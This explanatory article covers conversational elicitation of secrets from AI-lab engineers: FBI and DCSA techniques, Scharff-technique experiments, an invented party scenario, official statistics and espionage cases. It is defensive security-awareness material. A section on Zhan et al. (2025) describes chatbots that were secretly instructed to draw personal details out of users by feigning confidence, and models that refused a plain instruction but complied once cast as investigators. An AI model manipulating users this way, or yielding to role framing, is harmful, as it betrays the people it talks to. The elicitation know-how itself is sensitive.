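She gave him one of those bits by not objecting to his range. That ruled out 10 to 20 and 80 to 160, and choosing the low end then ruled out 40 to 80. If she had said only "somewhere in there", he would still have gained one bit. He didn't even need a range that contained the true figure, since every honest answer would have left him with a single doubling:

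| Her answer to "between 20 and 80?" | Range left, in trillions of tokens |
|---|---|
| "Less than that." | 10 to 20 |
| "The low end." | 20 to 40 |
| "The high end." | 40 to 80 |
| "More than that." | 80 to 160 |

As far as the questioner knows, the four answers are equally likely, so any one of them gives him two bits of information. A yes-or-no question, such as whether the figure is above 40 trillion, could have given him at most one bit.

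DCSA points out that an elicitor can then "adjust their bracket for their next target". Suppose he asks one of her colleagues whether the figure is between 20 and 40, and the colleague says it's the high end. The middle of that range on a scale of doublings is 20 × √2, or about 28, so he now has a range of 28 to 40. Each answer like this gives him one bit of information. After three such answers, including this one, the top of his range would be only about 9% above the bottom, although none of the lab's staff had told him a number.

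Real answers are harder to interpret. Most people don't think in doublings and would take the midpoint between 20 and 80 to be 50. An engineer whose lab used 45 trillion tokens might therefore say "the low end", and a listener who inferred a figure between 20 and 40 trillion would be wrong. If he instead infers a range of 20 to 50 trillion, he gains about 1.6 bits. The engineer might also be thinking of a different model, misremember the figure or mislead him on purpose. If one answer in five pointed to the wrong range, with the errors spread evenly over the other three, his average gain would fall to slightly less than one bit.

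A single bracketing question is not very suspicious, because engineers like estimating things out loud. A repeated question is easier to recognise, but only if colleagues tell each other what they were asked. DCSA's *Conferences, Conventions, or Tradeshows* lists as a warning sign a visitor who requests the same information from different people at a booth. In bracketing, the question also gets narrower each time.

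### The rest of the list

Several other techniques provoke the target into explaining or defending something. With feigned ignorance, the elicitor pretends to know little and lets the target teach him. DCSA finds this common in academia, where a request for help prompts people to lecture out of habit. A presenter who has explained the same chart repeatedly may be glad to give a beginner a longer explanation, which may include examples from her unpublished work. Feigned disbelief depends more on pride. If someone tells an engineer that nobody could train a model that size in six weeks, the quickest way to convince him is to explain how her team did it. Criticism of her employer has much the same effect. The FBI's example is a man who asks how a company won a contract when everybody knows that a competitor has better engineers.

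Other techniques make a secret look like common knowledge. An elicitor using assumed knowledge talks like an insider, perhaps by mentioning what "the computer network guys I used to work with" told him. Or he quotes reported facts, real or invented, so the target thinks the matter is already public. A leading question can be answered yes or no but assumes something is true. If a man asks an engineer whether she joined before the second training run failed, either answer seems to confirm that it did.

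May explains why this can work even on people who are trying to be careful. People who want to reveal some things and protect others keep estimating what the interviewer knows, and they see no point in holding back what he already has. If he seems to know more than he does, they will misjudge what is safe to reveal. But a wrong detail can expose him, and so can seeming to know too much. DCSA's *Counterintelligence Best Practices for Cleared Industry* lists a casual acquaintance who knows more about someone's work than expected as a likely indicator of an approach.

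That indicator is less useful in AI because rumours spread so fast. By July 2023, any stranger could have asked an OpenAI engineer about GPT-4's rumoured sixteen experts and cited a real article. If she had said the article was right, she would have confirmed the rumour, and correcting it would have revealed more.

A third group of techniques creates a feeling of closeness or friendly competition. In confidential bait, as the FBI describes it, the elicitor pretends to reveal something confidential, using words such as "just between you and me" or "off the record". The FBI lists this separately from quid pro quo, which it resembles, while DCSA treats the two as one technique. The supposed secret can be about a different subject from the one the elicitor wants, because much of the effect comes from the promise of discretion. In "Can you top this?" the elicitor tells an extreme story and hopes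 to hear a more extreme one. At a conference this could be a story about an expensive training run that was ruined. In mutual interest, the elicitor claims to share a hobby, background or experience, such as having brothers who served in the same war. The woman who told a Google engineer that she came from near his home town may have been using this technique, or her claim may have been true.

Some techniques disguise what the elicitor wants to know. In the one the FBI calls "macro to micro", the elicitor starts with a general topic and gradually narrows it. He might begin with the price of electricity, move on to data centres, ask whether the new site in Texas is open yet, and then ask whether the next model will train there. A good elicitor then returns through the same topics, so that the conversation ends on electricity again.

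In an oblique reference, the elicitor asks about one subject to learn about another. In the FBI's example, someone who wants to know how outside suppliers get into a building asks who catered an office party. Similarly, an engineer at an AI lab who complains that she can't leave town this month because she is on call may have revealed that a big training run is under way. DCSA describes a variant that would work well on researchers, in which the elicitor discusses a foreign or civilian system similar to the target's and waits for her to compare it with her own. Two people can compare the designs of open-weight models over lunch without doing anything wrong, but if one of them says, "Ours does that differently," she has disclosed something about her own lab's model.

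The elicitor makes a provocative statement to get the target to ask the questions. For example, he says, "I could kick myself for not taking that job offer," and she asks why he didn't. Because she asked, what he says next sounds innocent.

Two more of the FBI's techniques, good listening and word repetition, keep the target talking. A good listener is patient and sympathetic, agreeing, for example, that the target's manager sounds impossible. DCSA suggests that he can prompt her by complaining himself, perhaps about being behind at work, and that she may reply with news of delays or staff shortages. In word repetition, he repeats the last interesting thing she said ("Twelve days, huh?") and waits. Neither technique lets him choose what she talks about, so both are most useful once she is already on the right subject.

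The remaining techniques change who answers or why they answer. Targeting an outsider means asking someone who knows about an organisation but doesn't belong to it, such as a friend, relative, supplier or competitor. These people may not have been told what they shouldn't repeat. For a frontier lab, outsiders would include its employees' housemates and former colleagues, its data-labelling firms and the company that rents it chips. The friends who pass gossip about rival companies to Shlegeris are also outsiders.

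In a sham interview, which the FBI calls a ruse interview, someone posing as a headhunter phones the target and asks about her experience and recent projects. She has good reason to be specific, because vague answers don't get people hired. Real recruiters ask the same questions, so the most useful thing to check is whether the job exists. A sham survey hides a few important questions among many dull ones, or provides an excuse to start talking. DCSA adds the paper review, in which an expert is asked to comment on a manuscript close to her own work. For example, a reviewer who knows from her employer's experiments that the method fails on large models might say so in her report, thinking she is helping the author. Most such requests are harmless, as DCSA acknowledges, and science depends on people agreeing to them.

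### An after-party, from the target's side

In practice, an elicitor would mix these techniques, as in the following invented conversation. An engineer who prepares training data at a frontier lab is at a sponsor's party on the third night of a conference. She has drunk two glasses of wine and has had nobody to talk to for a while.

A man at the bar tells a researcher that he went to her old university. They talk for ten minutes about how bad the canteen was, and she is relieved to have found somebody who doesn't want to talk about AI. If he is an elicitor, he is using the technique called "mutual interest", and he probably read the name of the university on her public profile that afternoon.

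A provocative statement prompts the listener to ask a question. For example, a man at an AI conference tells a woman that he works for a start-up that trains small models and that he regrets joining. She asks why, as almost anybody would, and from then on she feels that she was the one who brought up work.

In a quid pro quo, one person shares a confidence to draw one out in return. For example, a man tells a researcher from another lab that he shouldn't really be saying this, but his lab has run out of good text. They are training on the same data four times over, and the model has started getting worse. She feels sorry for him and knows how to solve the problem. "Four times is nothing," she says. "We go round the good stuff more than that. You just have to clean it properly first." She means to cheer up a stranger, but she has told him that her lab repeats its best text more than four times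 and that cleaning it first makes this possible.

He says he supposes they could always add text written by another model, but that everybody knows this stops working when a model gets big. She has heard people say this for years and finds it slightly annoying. "It works fine for maths," she says. She has corrected a false statement, and he can now infer that her lab uses such text in its large models. Since she mentioned only maths, he may also guess that it worked less well for other subjects.

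He doesn't follow up on this. He asks whether she would like another drink, and she says she had better not. She notices nothing unusual. One of the Scharff tactics May lists is to treat new information as unimportant or already known.

He then says that a lab like hers must have all the text it wants, and asks whether it has 20 trillion tokens or 80. This time she notices that he is asking for a confidential figure, and she doesn't intend to give it to him. She answers, "Low end of that," and is pleased that she didn't say the number. But if he started with the same uncertainty as the listener in the calculation, her answer has given him the same two bits of information.

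He says he can't imagine how one person keeps that much text clean, and that she must be extremely good at it. She laughs. "It isn't me. Oskar in the Zurich office wrote practically the whole filter." By flattering her, he has learned Oskar's name, where he works and a reason to hire him. They talk about the canteen again, then about flights home. He gives her his card and goes to look for his friends.

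If asked the next morning whether she had said anything she shouldn't, she would probably mention the token count, because she was being careful only then. She might not think of the other things she gave away, because she said them while comforting somebody, correcting a mistake and giving a colleague the credit he deserved.

The man may be who he said he was. A tired engineer at a start-up that had run out of data could have said all of this and gone home with some useful advice. Looking back, she might notice that he talked only about training data, apart from the canteen and the flights, and that he kept offering claims for her to improve on. That would be weak evidence against him, since his company was short of training data and people often talk about their problems.

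His start-up and his behaviour towards other people at the conference would be easier to check. DCSA's signs include a follow-up email after the target returns to the office, though a new friend might also send one. If her colleague mentions at breakfast that a friendly man from a start-up asked him whether the lab had used closer to 20 trillion or 40 trillion tokens, the two of them have good reason to report both conversations.

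## Do experiments show that the techniques work?

The engineer at the party became guarded only when the man asked for a figure, after she had already told him several other things. Psychologists have tested whether friendly conversation has this effect, mostly by imitating Hanns Scharff's methods. People in their experiments quite reliably misjudge how much they have given away. The results are less consistent on whether people tell a friendly interviewer more than they would tell someone who asked directly.

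### Scharff's method in the laboratory

Scharff noticed that captured airmen protected their secrets in three ways, according to an article from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats. They said little, they tried to work out what he was after so that they could keep it from him, and they saw no point in hiding what he already knew. Psychologists have turned his ways of getting round these defences into five tactics, which together make up the Scharff technique:

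- **Friendly approach:** the interviewer is pleasant and respectful throughout.
- **Not pressing for information:** he asks few questions or none, and tells stories with gaps that the other person can fill.
- **Illusion of knowing it all:** he begins by setting out, accurately and in detail, what he already knows.
- **Claims:** he states something he is unsure of and waits for the other person to confirm or deny it.
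- **Ignoring new information:** he treats whatever she adds as unimportant or as old news.

When an interviewer starts by showing a source what he knows, it impresses her, and if she wants to seem helpful, she has to add something he hasn't said. If he starts with a question instead, she can offer him facts he already has.

In the standard experiment, a volunteer reads about a fictional group that is planning a bomb attack. She plays an informant, or "source", who needs help from the police but also sympathises with the group. The researchers therefore tell her to reveal neither too little nor too much. She then talks to a police contact, usually by phone. He uses either the Scharff technique or the direct approach, which mixes open-ended questions with specific ones, such as where the bomb will go off.

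In May's version, the source has 24 facts available during the call, and the interviewer already knows 12 of them. People who don't know what the researchers expect to find listen to the recording and count how many of the other 12 she reveals. She also marks on two checklists what she thinks she told him and what she thinks he knew beforehand.

The second checklist is needed because a source can remember everything she said and still misjudge how much she gave away. Suppose she reveals six facts the interviewer didn't know. She marks all six as things she told him but believes he already knew four, so she thinks she gave him only two new facts. May found that sources overestimated the interviewer's knowledge mainly on points he had presented to them as claims.

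### Do people reveal more, or only notice less?

The first test, *Eliciting intelligence from sources*, compared the technique with open-ended questions alone and with specific questions alone. Later experiments compared it with the direct approach. May, Granhag and Oleszkiewicz (2014), in *Eliciting Intelligence Using the Scharff-Technique*, ran one by phone with 90 people. *Eliciting human intelligence* covers three more, including one in which people met the interviewer face to face and were free to lie, and one in which sources differed in how much they knew or how willing they were to talk. Granhag, Oleszkiewicz and Kleinman (2016), in *Eliciting information from small cells of sources*, had people work on the plot in groups of three and then interviewed each person alone.

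| Experiment | People | New information, compared with questioning | What sources thought they had revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Eliciting intelligence from sources* | 93 | About the same | Less than sources who faced specific questions thought |
| *Eliciting human intelligence*, by phone | 60 | More | Too little |
| May and colleagues, by phone | 90 | More | Too little |
| *Eliciting human intelligence*, face to face | 119 | More, if every claim was correct | Too little |
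| *Eliciting human intelligence*, four types of source | 200 | More, especially from less cooperative sources | Too little |
| May, with 24 facts | 93 | More | Too little |
| Granhag and colleagues, groups of three | 180 | The same | Too little |

In at least five of these experiments, people who were asked direct questions made the opposite mistake and thought they had revealed more than they had. According to CREST, this happens because questions make an interviewer look ignorant, so sources think almost anything they say is new to the interviewer.

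Luke (2020), in *A meta‐analytic review of experimental tests of the interrogation technique*, combined the results of the experiments then available. He concluded that the Scharff technique draws out more new information, makes the interviewer seem better informed, and leads people to underestimate how much they have revealed.

The gain in information is the less dependable of these results, since two of the seven experiments in the table didn't find one. According to May, the researchers who ran the first test blamed the interviewers' delivery, which mixed the display of knowledge with the claims. Interviewers in the next experiments finished the display before making any claims, and got better results. The researchers' explanation is reasonable, but they came up with it after seeing the result, and it doesn't account for the groups of three.

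It is also uncertain how well the technique hides what the interviewer wants to know. CREST's article says studies consistently find that it hides the interviewer's aims better. But May reports that in the experiments with 60 and 90 people, sources found the aims about as easy to read with the Scharff technique as with direct questions. The experiments with 119 and 200 people did find a difference.

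After the Scharff technique, people in the groups of three also overestimated how much the other members had told the interviewer. This mistake could matter at an AI lab, because an engineer who believes that her colleagues have already talked about a method may see little point in keeping it secret.

### Can interviewers learn it?

Experiments in which students play informants and a researcher follows a script are very different from professional practice. Oleszkiewicz, Granhag and Kleinman (2017), in *Eliciting information from human sources*, came closer by recruiting 64 Norwegian police officers who handle informants. They trained half of the officers in the Scharff technique and let the rest interview however they liked, with police trainees playing the sources. The trained handlers collected more new information, and their sources thought the handlers were less eager to get it.

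Norwegian military intelligence officers got weaker results from a training session of two and a half hours. Each of their sources, most of them psychology students, knew 24 facts that the officer didn't. The 17 trained officers learned an average of 4.9 of these per source, compared with 4.2 for the 19 untrained officers. Chance could easily produce a gap of this size (p = 0.14). Training accounted for about 6% of the variation in how much sources revealed (η² = 0.06).

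The two groups of sources differed much more clearly in how much they thought they had revealed. Sources who talked to untrained officers thought they had given away 7.3 new facts on average, but had given away 4.2. Those who talked to trained officers thought they had given away 5.4, but had given away 4.9. The trained officers' sources were roughly right on average, whereas people in the laboratory had underestimated how much they revealed. About a third of the trained officers' sources did underestimate, compared with 13% of the untrained officers' sources.

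The number of questions probably explains part of this. Untrained officers asked about 34 questions per interview, and trained officers asked 7 or 8. The more questions an officer asked, the more the source tended to overestimate what she had revealed, but officers who asked more questions didn't learn more.

The officers' sources were equally willing to talk again whether or not their interviewer had taken the training. This doesn't support May's suggestion that people who think they have given little away should be more willing to talk again, which would help an elicitor who wants a second meeting. The Scharff technique does seem to keep working in later conversations. In Oleszkiewicz, Granhag and Kleinman's *Gathering human intelligence via repeated interviewing*, 66 students played informants who talked to the interviewer more than once, and May reports that the technique did better than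 direct questions on most measures.

Only one of the 19 untrained officers used a claim to draw out a fact, and did so just once. These officers collect intelligence for a living, so the tactic may be less common among professionals than its place in the official catalogues suggests. But they were interviewing an informant who knew what their job was, and they might behave differently with a stranger at a reception.

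### Correct guesses and deliberate mistakes

The experiments give only mixed support for making deliberate false statements, the technique that looks powerful in the tracer story. In the face-to-face experiment with 119 people, all-correct claims worked better than a mixture of correct and incorrect ones. May and colleagues found that correct claims also hid the interviewer's aims better, perhaps because a source who hears a wrong claim guesses what the interviewer wants to know.

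*Eliciting Human Intelligence with the Scharff technique* (Webbink, 2020) partly contradicts this. In Webbink's experiment with 307 people, the technique drew out more information in total than direct questions did, but only when the interviewer mixed correct and incorrect claims. A correct claim worked better than a direct question for obtaining one particular fact, but an incorrect claim didn't. This is a master's thesis, but it had more participants than any experiment in the table. An occasional mistake may make people talk more in general, perhaps because the interviewer seems less formidable, but that is speculation.

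Logic alone doesn't explain the advantage of correct claims. Suppose an interviewer knows that an attack will take place at one of two shopping centres, and he names one of them. Whether the source says yes or no, he learns which one it is. So if correct claims work better, it must be because people are more willing to confirm a correct claim than to reject a wrong one, perhaps since agreeing hardly feels like revealing anything.

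A real elicitor can't follow the advice to make only correct claims because, unlike the researchers who wrote the interviewer's script, he doesn't know which claims are correct. He can choose between his best guess and something he believes is wrong, and for a single fact, the experiments favour the best guess. An engineer should therefore be at least as careful with "You repeat your best text several times, of course" as with a silly remark about her field, since even a nod would give him information.

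The experiments may also underestimate how well false statements draw out information, because none of them tests an expert's urge to correct a mistake. A volunteer who learned about a fictional plot half an hour ago has no professional pride in it and may let a mistake stand.

The timing of the interviewer's claims can also matter. In May's experiment, claims drew out more information than specific questions did only if they came before the first open-ended question. The exact wording may matter less. Levtova (2019), in *Eliciting intelligence using the Scharff-technique*, tested new phrasings on 252 people online and found that claims still hid the interviewer's aim better than direct questions did.

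### Showing knowledge without announcing it

Scharff's illusion of knowing it all resembles the FBI's "assumed knowledge". May and Granhag (2016), in *Using the Scharff-technique to elicit information*, asked whether an interviewer should say he is well informed or just start describing what he knows. In two experiments with 60 people each, every interviewer described the same seven things about the fictional group, but half first said they already had "most of the most important information".

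The announcement backfired, because people who heard it thought the interviewer knew less, and searched more for gaps in his knowledge, than people who hadn't heard it. Claiming to know a lot seems to make people look for what the speaker has left out.

May and Granhag measured only impressions. The interviewer ended the call before the source could tell him anything, so the experiment did not test whether the quieter approach draws out more facts. The effect of that approach on suspicion still matters at parties. A stranger who claims to know all about a lab's next model will probably put its engineers on guard, while one who mentions two correct details in passing and moves on may not.

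### Gifts and confidences

*Trick with treat* (Happ, Melzer and Steffgen, 2016) tested the sense of obligation behind quid pro quo. Student interviewers in three Luxembourg towns asked 1,208 people to answer a two-minute survey about computers. One question was "What is your password?" The interviewers gave some people chocolates at the start, some immediately before the password question, and some only at the end.

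Among people who had not yet received chocolates, 29.8% gave a password, compared with 39.9% of those who got them at the start and 47.9% of those who got them just before the question. The increase from the early gift was not statistically significant (p = 0.072), but the increase from the later gift was (p < 0.001). This suggests that an elicitor who buys someone a drink is more likely to get an answer by asking soon afterwards.

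The interviewers couldn't check whether the passwords were real. *Social Engineering by Chocolate* (Melzer and Steffgen, 2016) reports that 18.4% of people, when asked afterwards, admitted to having lied about the password. The percentages for the three groups cover only the 724 people who said they had told the truth, and leaving the others out could distort the comparison. If we count each person left out as a refusal, the gap is smaller but remains, with 76 of 426 people (18%) giving a password before receiving anything and 101 of 373 (27%) doing so just after the gift.

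The gift was also chocolate rather than a secret, and people can repay chocolate with thanks. The 29.8% figure may be more alarming, because those people said they had given a true password to a stranger who had only asked politely.

### Chatbots that draw people out

In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) tested whether a chatbot can draw out personal information by appearing to confide in people. They gave chatbots four different sets of hidden instructions and randomly assigned 502 people to talk to one chatbot each. The participants knew only that the researchers wanted to hear about their experience of using the chatbot.

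An ordinary chatbot made conversation. A direct one asked for personal details at every turn, and a helpful one dealt with the user's request before asking for them. The "reciprocal" chatbot did everything the helpful one did, and also sympathised, told short stories about other people's experiences and promised confidentiality. A person who did the same at a party would be using several of the FBI's techniques, including good listening, quid pro quo and confidential bait.

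All three prying chatbots collected much more personal information than the ordinary one. The direct and helpful chatbots collected the most, in about equal amounts, followed by the reciprocal one. But people saw less risk in talking to the reciprocal chatbot, and trusted it about as much as the ordinary one. They also lied to it less than to the direct and helpful ones. Zhan and colleagues confirmed that 40 people had given false details, mostly by comparing their answers with the recruitment site's records. Of these, 33 had talked to the direct or helpful chatbot and only 4 to the reciprocal one.

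Zhan and colleagues call the reciprocal approach the most effective. That is true only if honest answers and a lack of suspicion matter more than how much people reveal, as they may well for an elicitor. Similarly, in the Scharff experiments, the subtle method had a clearer effect on what people noticed than on how much they said.

Conversation itself also seems to make people disclose more. When the researchers offered a form asking for personal details in return for a more personalised chat, 24% of people disclosed something, compared with more than 90% of those who talked to a prying chatbot.

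Building these chatbots took little skill. The models refused a plain instruction to collect personal details, but complied when the researchers gave them the role of an investigator. Zhan and colleagues used three small or mid-sized models that anyone could download in 2024, and the largest seemed to collect more details without making people much warier. Better models are now easy to get, and an elicitor could use one to pose as a friendly recruiter and write to hundreds of engineers at once.

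It is much less clear whether engineers would tell a chatbot about a training run. People most often told Zhan's chatbots their age, hobbies and country. Many of us would tell a stranger these details, and nobody had signed an agreement to keep them secret.

### From role-play to a party

These experiments leave out much of the FBI's catalogue. They don't isolate the effect of flattery, and they don't test bracketing, feigned ignorance, feigned disbelief, criticism of an employer, competitive storytelling, oblique references or the gradual move from a general topic to a narrow one. They also don't test the effect of alcohol. They test friendliness only partially, because the Scharff interviewers usually combined it with all their other tactics.

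The biggest difference between the laboratory and a party is that the volunteers knew they were being interviewed. They knew the interviewer worked with the police and wanted information about the group, even if they couldn't tell which facts he lacked. An engineer who thinks she is chatting has no reason to limit what she says, so elicitation should be easier at a party than the experiments suggest.

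Other differences make elicitation harder at a conference or party. The Scharff interviewer begins by reciting many accurate facts, half of the total in May's version. A stranger who recited twelve accurate facts about an unreleased model would alarm its engineers. An elicitor at a party may have only rumours, some of them wrong. The engineer can also walk away and has a job to lose, while the volunteers typically risked only a small payment.

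The comparison with the direct approach is also less helpful than it looks, because no sensible elicitor would ask someone he had just met a series of specific questions. To find out how much the techniques add at a conference, researchers would have to compare a trained elicitor with an ordinary curious visitor, who is also friendly, knows something about the subject and makes wrong guesses. The Scharff experiments don't include anyone like that. Granhag also helped to run nearly all of them, so few of the results come from researchers with no stake in the method.

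Like the volunteers, the engineer has reasons both to talk and to hold back. She wants to be good company and seem competent, but she also wants to keep her employer's secrets. Neequaye, Luke and Kollback (2024), in *Managing disclosure outcomes in intelligence interviews*, argue that people in this position weigh each piece of information separately rather than choosing a general level of openness. In two experiments, with 300 and 369 people who could win or lose points by talking, participants were more likely to disclose something when they expected to benefit from it, though individuals differed a great deal.

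This fits the engineer at the party, who guarded the token count but gave away Oskar's name. Praising a colleague brought her a small, immediate pleasure, and she saw no harm in it. If people decide this way, an elicitor only has to draw out facts whose value she hasn't noticed, and doesn't need to weaken her loyalty to her employer.

Someone seeking a lab's secrets may not need much technique to learn some of them. Neequaye and colleagues point out that people in the Scharff experiments regularly gave up some information when the interviewer just asked for it. Researchers also generally gave every new fact the same weight when they scored the interviews, whether it was the date of the attack or the number of people in the group. But at an AI lab, one remark about a failed method could be worth more to a rival than a dozen facts about who sits where.

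## How often does this happen at conferences and social events?

Nobody knows how often people elicit secrets at AI events, and it would be hard to find out because the target may not notice. The engineer at the party, for example, thought she had kept the token count to herself, so she had nothing to report. Security offices hear mostly about attempts that failed or made somebody uneasy.

Reports make elicitors look clumsier than they are, because targets are more likely to notice clumsy attempts. Suppose, using invented figures, that people try to elicit secrets from a lab's staff 100 times in a year. Forty attempts are clumsy, and the targets notice a quarter of them. Sixty are skilful, and the targets notice one in twenty. If staff report everything they notice, the security office receives ten reports of clumsy attempts and three of skilful ones. It hears about only 13 of the 100 attempts,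 and most of those 13 are clumsy even though most of the 100 were skilful.

Reports can also exaggerate the problem, because innocent people ask suspicious questions. In the invented conference week described earlier, 340 people asked a lab's staff a pointed question about unpublished work, and only 10 of them were elicitors. If staff reported one in twenty of these conversations at random, the lab would receive 17 reports, and there would be about a 60% chance that none of them concerned an elicitor. Reports could rise because there are more elicitors, or only because more staff have recently attended a security briefing.

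### The official count

The best-known official figures come from the American defence industry, where companies with classified contracts must report suspicious contacts to DCSA. According to IANS, DCSA's 2026 report recorded roughly 2,900 incidents in fiscal 2025 of foreign entities seeking sensitive information or technology from these companies and from universities doing similar work. The previous report recorded more than 2,700.

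An incident here means a probable attempt, which may have failed. In an earlier edition of the report, *Targeting U.S. Technologies*, DCSA says it looks for signs that someone at least probably tried to get unauthorized access to classified information or technology, or to compromise an employee with a clearance. About 12,550 facilities had to report in fiscal 2021. If the number is similar now, 2,900 incidents a year is about one for every four facilities. DCSA says it can't estimate in a public report how much targeting companies fail to notice or report.

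Officials also give different figures for how many reports are serious. DVIDS, the US military's news service, gives over 32,000 reports in a year, of which DCSA considered 3,000 to 4,000 serious. In Air University's *Agency Protects DOD Classified Work From Adversaries*, an official cites 30,000 suspicious contacts a year and "4,000 or 5,000 credible reports of enemy activity". For the previous report, IANS gives about 32,000 contacts and a little over 2,700 incidents. Depending on the source, between 8% and 17% of reports are serious. The officials may be talking about different years or using different definitions.

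These differences are much larger than the rise from 2,700 to 2,900, so the rise is weak evidence that foreign collectors have become more active. The number of suspicious contacts reported fell by almost a third over the same period, to a little over 22,000. Companies may have sent fewer false alarms, or DCSA may have judged a larger share of the reports to be serious. GAO, Congress's auditing office, found in 2026 that DCSA's computer system lacks analytic tools that would make risks and regional trends easier to spot. GAO also found that DCSA does less than 40% of its required inspections of contractors' facilities.

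The published highlights say little about conferences. DCSA (2026) summarised its report for fiscal 2024 in a press release, which lists the most common methods:

| Method | Share of reported attempts |
|---|---|
| Sending in a résumé | 28% |
| Exploiting experts, for example through paid consultations | 21% |
| Exploiting business activities, such as partnerships and supplier relationships | 16% |

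The release also describes email as the most common channel, used in 32% of incidents, but gives no figure for conferences or personal contact. If email was the most common, conferences must have accounted for less than 32% of that year's roughly 2,700 incidents, or fewer than about 870, and possibly far fewer.

Even an exact figure for conferences would include more than elicitation, because DCSA's guidance on conferences also covers theft of equipment on display, attempts to get into visitors' laptops and phones, and forbidden photography. The figure might also leave out a collector who first meets an engineer at a private party nearby, because DCSA defines this kind of contact as one that begins during an event such as a conference or trade show.

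The exploited experts category is probably closer to elicitation. It made up 21% of the total, about 570 incidents, and includes cases where a client pays a specialist to answer questions. The specialist may not know who wants the answers or why.

For AI companies, the biggest problem with all these figures is that they leave out most of the industry. They cover organisations cleared for classified work, so a lab's staff have no duty to tell DCSA about a strange conversation at NeurIPS unless the lab also does cleared work. The technologies that collectors wanted most in fiscal 2024 included aeronautic systems and software. The figures count only foreign attempts, so they also leave out American competitors and investors. Nobody publishes an equivalent count for frontier labs.

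### Cases from outside AI

We can't estimate how common elicitation is from recorded cases, but they show what collectors ask and learn. In December 1944 the Office of Strategic Services, America's wartime intelligence agency, sent Moe Berg to Zurich to find out whether Germany was close to building an atomic bomb. Berg was a former professional baseball catcher who spoke German and had learned some nuclear physics for the job. Werner Heisenberg, one of Germany's leading nuclear physicists, was lecturing at the city's technical university. According to Nicholas Dawidoff's biography *The Catcher Was a Spy* (1994), Berg sat in the audience with a pistol, under orders to shoot Heisenberg if Berg became convinced that a German bomb was near.

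Berg learned nothing about a bomb from the lecture, which was about the mathematics of colliding particles. He learned more at a dinner held by Paul Scherrer, Heisenberg's Swiss host. A guest said that Heisenberg would have to admit the war was lost. Heisenberg agreed, but added that it would have been so good if Germany had won. Berg took this to mean that Heisenberg wasn't expecting a decisive weapon. Afterwards Berg walked with him through the streets and asked more questions, apparently without learning much else. Heisenberg didn't know that Berg worked for American intelligence.

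Heisenberg's useful remark contained no physics, so he could have made it while following a strict rule against discussing his research. The guest who drew it out with a provocative statement may have had no hidden purpose. Similarly, an engineer who tells a stranger that her lab has already lost the race may be revealing that its next model is a disappointment, even if she never mentions the model.

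Berg was right that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. But Heisenberg's gloom was weak evidence, because he could have expected defeat even if a weapon was a year from completion. A few weeks earlier, American investigators had already found German scientific papers in Strasbourg that pointed to the same conclusion, so Berg's evening in Zurich probably just made his superiors more confident in it.

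Xu Yanjun's case shows how an invitation to speak can lead to requests for documents. Xu was an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence service. According to the US Justice Department, from at least 2013 he looked for experts at leading aviation companies and brought them to China, often by first inviting them to give a university talk. In 2017 an engineer at GE Aviation in Ohio accepted such an invitation from a university in Nanjing. GE made a composite jet engine fan that no other company had managed to copy.

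The engineer's hosts paid his travel costs and a fee, and introduced him to Xu, who used a false name and said he worked for an association that promoted science and technology. The following January, Xu asked him for information about "system specification, design process". By then the engineer was cooperating with the FBI, and he sent a two-page document that GE had agreed to release. Xu then asked for a list of the files on his work computer and suggested meeting in Europe. Belgian police arrested Xu when he arrived in April 2018. An American jury convicted him in 2021 of attempted theft of trade secrets and conspiracy to commit economic espionage, and a judge later sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

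A professional speaker would have found little to object to in the invitation, since universities often invite engineers from industry and pay their expenses. When Xu asked for GE's design process, he was no longer using elicitation, because he was openly requesting company information. Prosecutors showed that he tried to obtain documents, but it is much less clear what his side learned from the talk and the meals around it, which would matter more for judging elicitation.

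Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean doctoral student, did more of his work through conversation. According to the Justice Department's account of his 2020 guilty plea, he gave a presentation in Beijing in 2015 about politics in South-East Asia. Afterwards, people who said they represented Chinese think tanks offered him money for political reports. He came to understand that they worked for Chinese intelligence, and they later asked him to find Americans who could supply information that wasn't public.

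Yeo found many of these people on a professional networking site. His handlers told him to ask whether they were unhappy at work, were short of money or had children to support. An American civilian who worked on the F-35B fighter for the Air Force told Yeo he had money problems, and gave him information about what Japan's purchase of F-35s would mean for the region. A US Army officer told Yeo his tours in Afghanistan had traumatised him. Yeo later paid him at least $2,000 to write a report on how an American withdrawal from Afghanistan would affect China. Yeo said the reports were for clients in Asia, but he passed them to Chinese intelligence.

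His questions about work and money resemble the FBI's example of the stranger who asks about job satisfaction. He learned from the answers whom to approach with an offer. The people who wrote reports for him knew they were selling their expertise, but he hid the real customer from them. The case mixes elicitation with paid consulting and would fit DCSA's category of exploited experts better than any category for conferences.

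American intelligence uses conferences too. In *Spy Schools* (2017), the journalist Daniel Golden reports that the CIA secretly staged scientific conferences to draw Iranian nuclear scientists out of their country, so that its officers could approach them alone and press them to defect. The agency spent millions of dollars on this, so it evidently thought conferences were good places to meet scientists. But its main aim was to recruit them, and officers have much less need to draw secrets out of a scientist in casual conversation if he defects.

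All these cases became public for reasons that seldom apply to a conversation at a party. Berg left notes and reports that historians could read after the war. The FBI identified Xu's target and persuaded him to cooperate, and Yeo admitted what he had done. An elicitor who asks a few good questions at a reception and then flies home probably leaves no such record.

### What is known about AI staff

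The Wall Street Journal published a long report on spying in the AI industry in October 2026, followed by the Financial Times in November and the New York Times on 2 December. The incidents they describe differ widely in how the information was supposed to get out and in how much anyone has proved. The table also includes a phishing campaign that the security company Proofpoint described in October.

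| Incident | Method | What has been established |
|---|---|---|
| A woman approaches a Google engineer at a gym | Conversation, possibly romantic | Google's security team thought she was most likely a spy; no reported charge |
| Linwei Ding takes documents from Google | Copying files | Conviction in January 2026 |
| A recorder turns up in an OpenAI conference room | Bugging | One charge; the defendant has pleaded not guilty |
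| A Russian follows staff of Palantir, a data analysis company | Alleged stalking | Charge |
| People apply for jobs at Anthropic under false names | Deceptive job applications | Anthropic's own statement to investors |
| Hackers pose as an Anthropic employee | Phishing | Proofpoint's analysis |

The gym is the only one of these places where the reported approach was a conversation, and it wasn't an AI event. According to IANS, a second person confirmed the engineer's account to the New York Times. That makes his description of the meeting more likely to be accurate, but it doesn't show what the woman wanted. Google's security team may have had good grounds for its conclusion, since it could have checked her name or compared her with people in other reports, but the public account doesn't include those grounds. It also doesn't describe her asking about his work or learning anything about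 how Google trains its models.

Someone on that team told the New York Times that suspected honey traps had become almost twice as common in a year. The estimate has no starting number, so this could mean a rise from 4 to 8 or from 400 to 800. The incidents are also unconfirmed. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic warned staff about strangers that year, and staff who have just been warned are likely to report more strangers.

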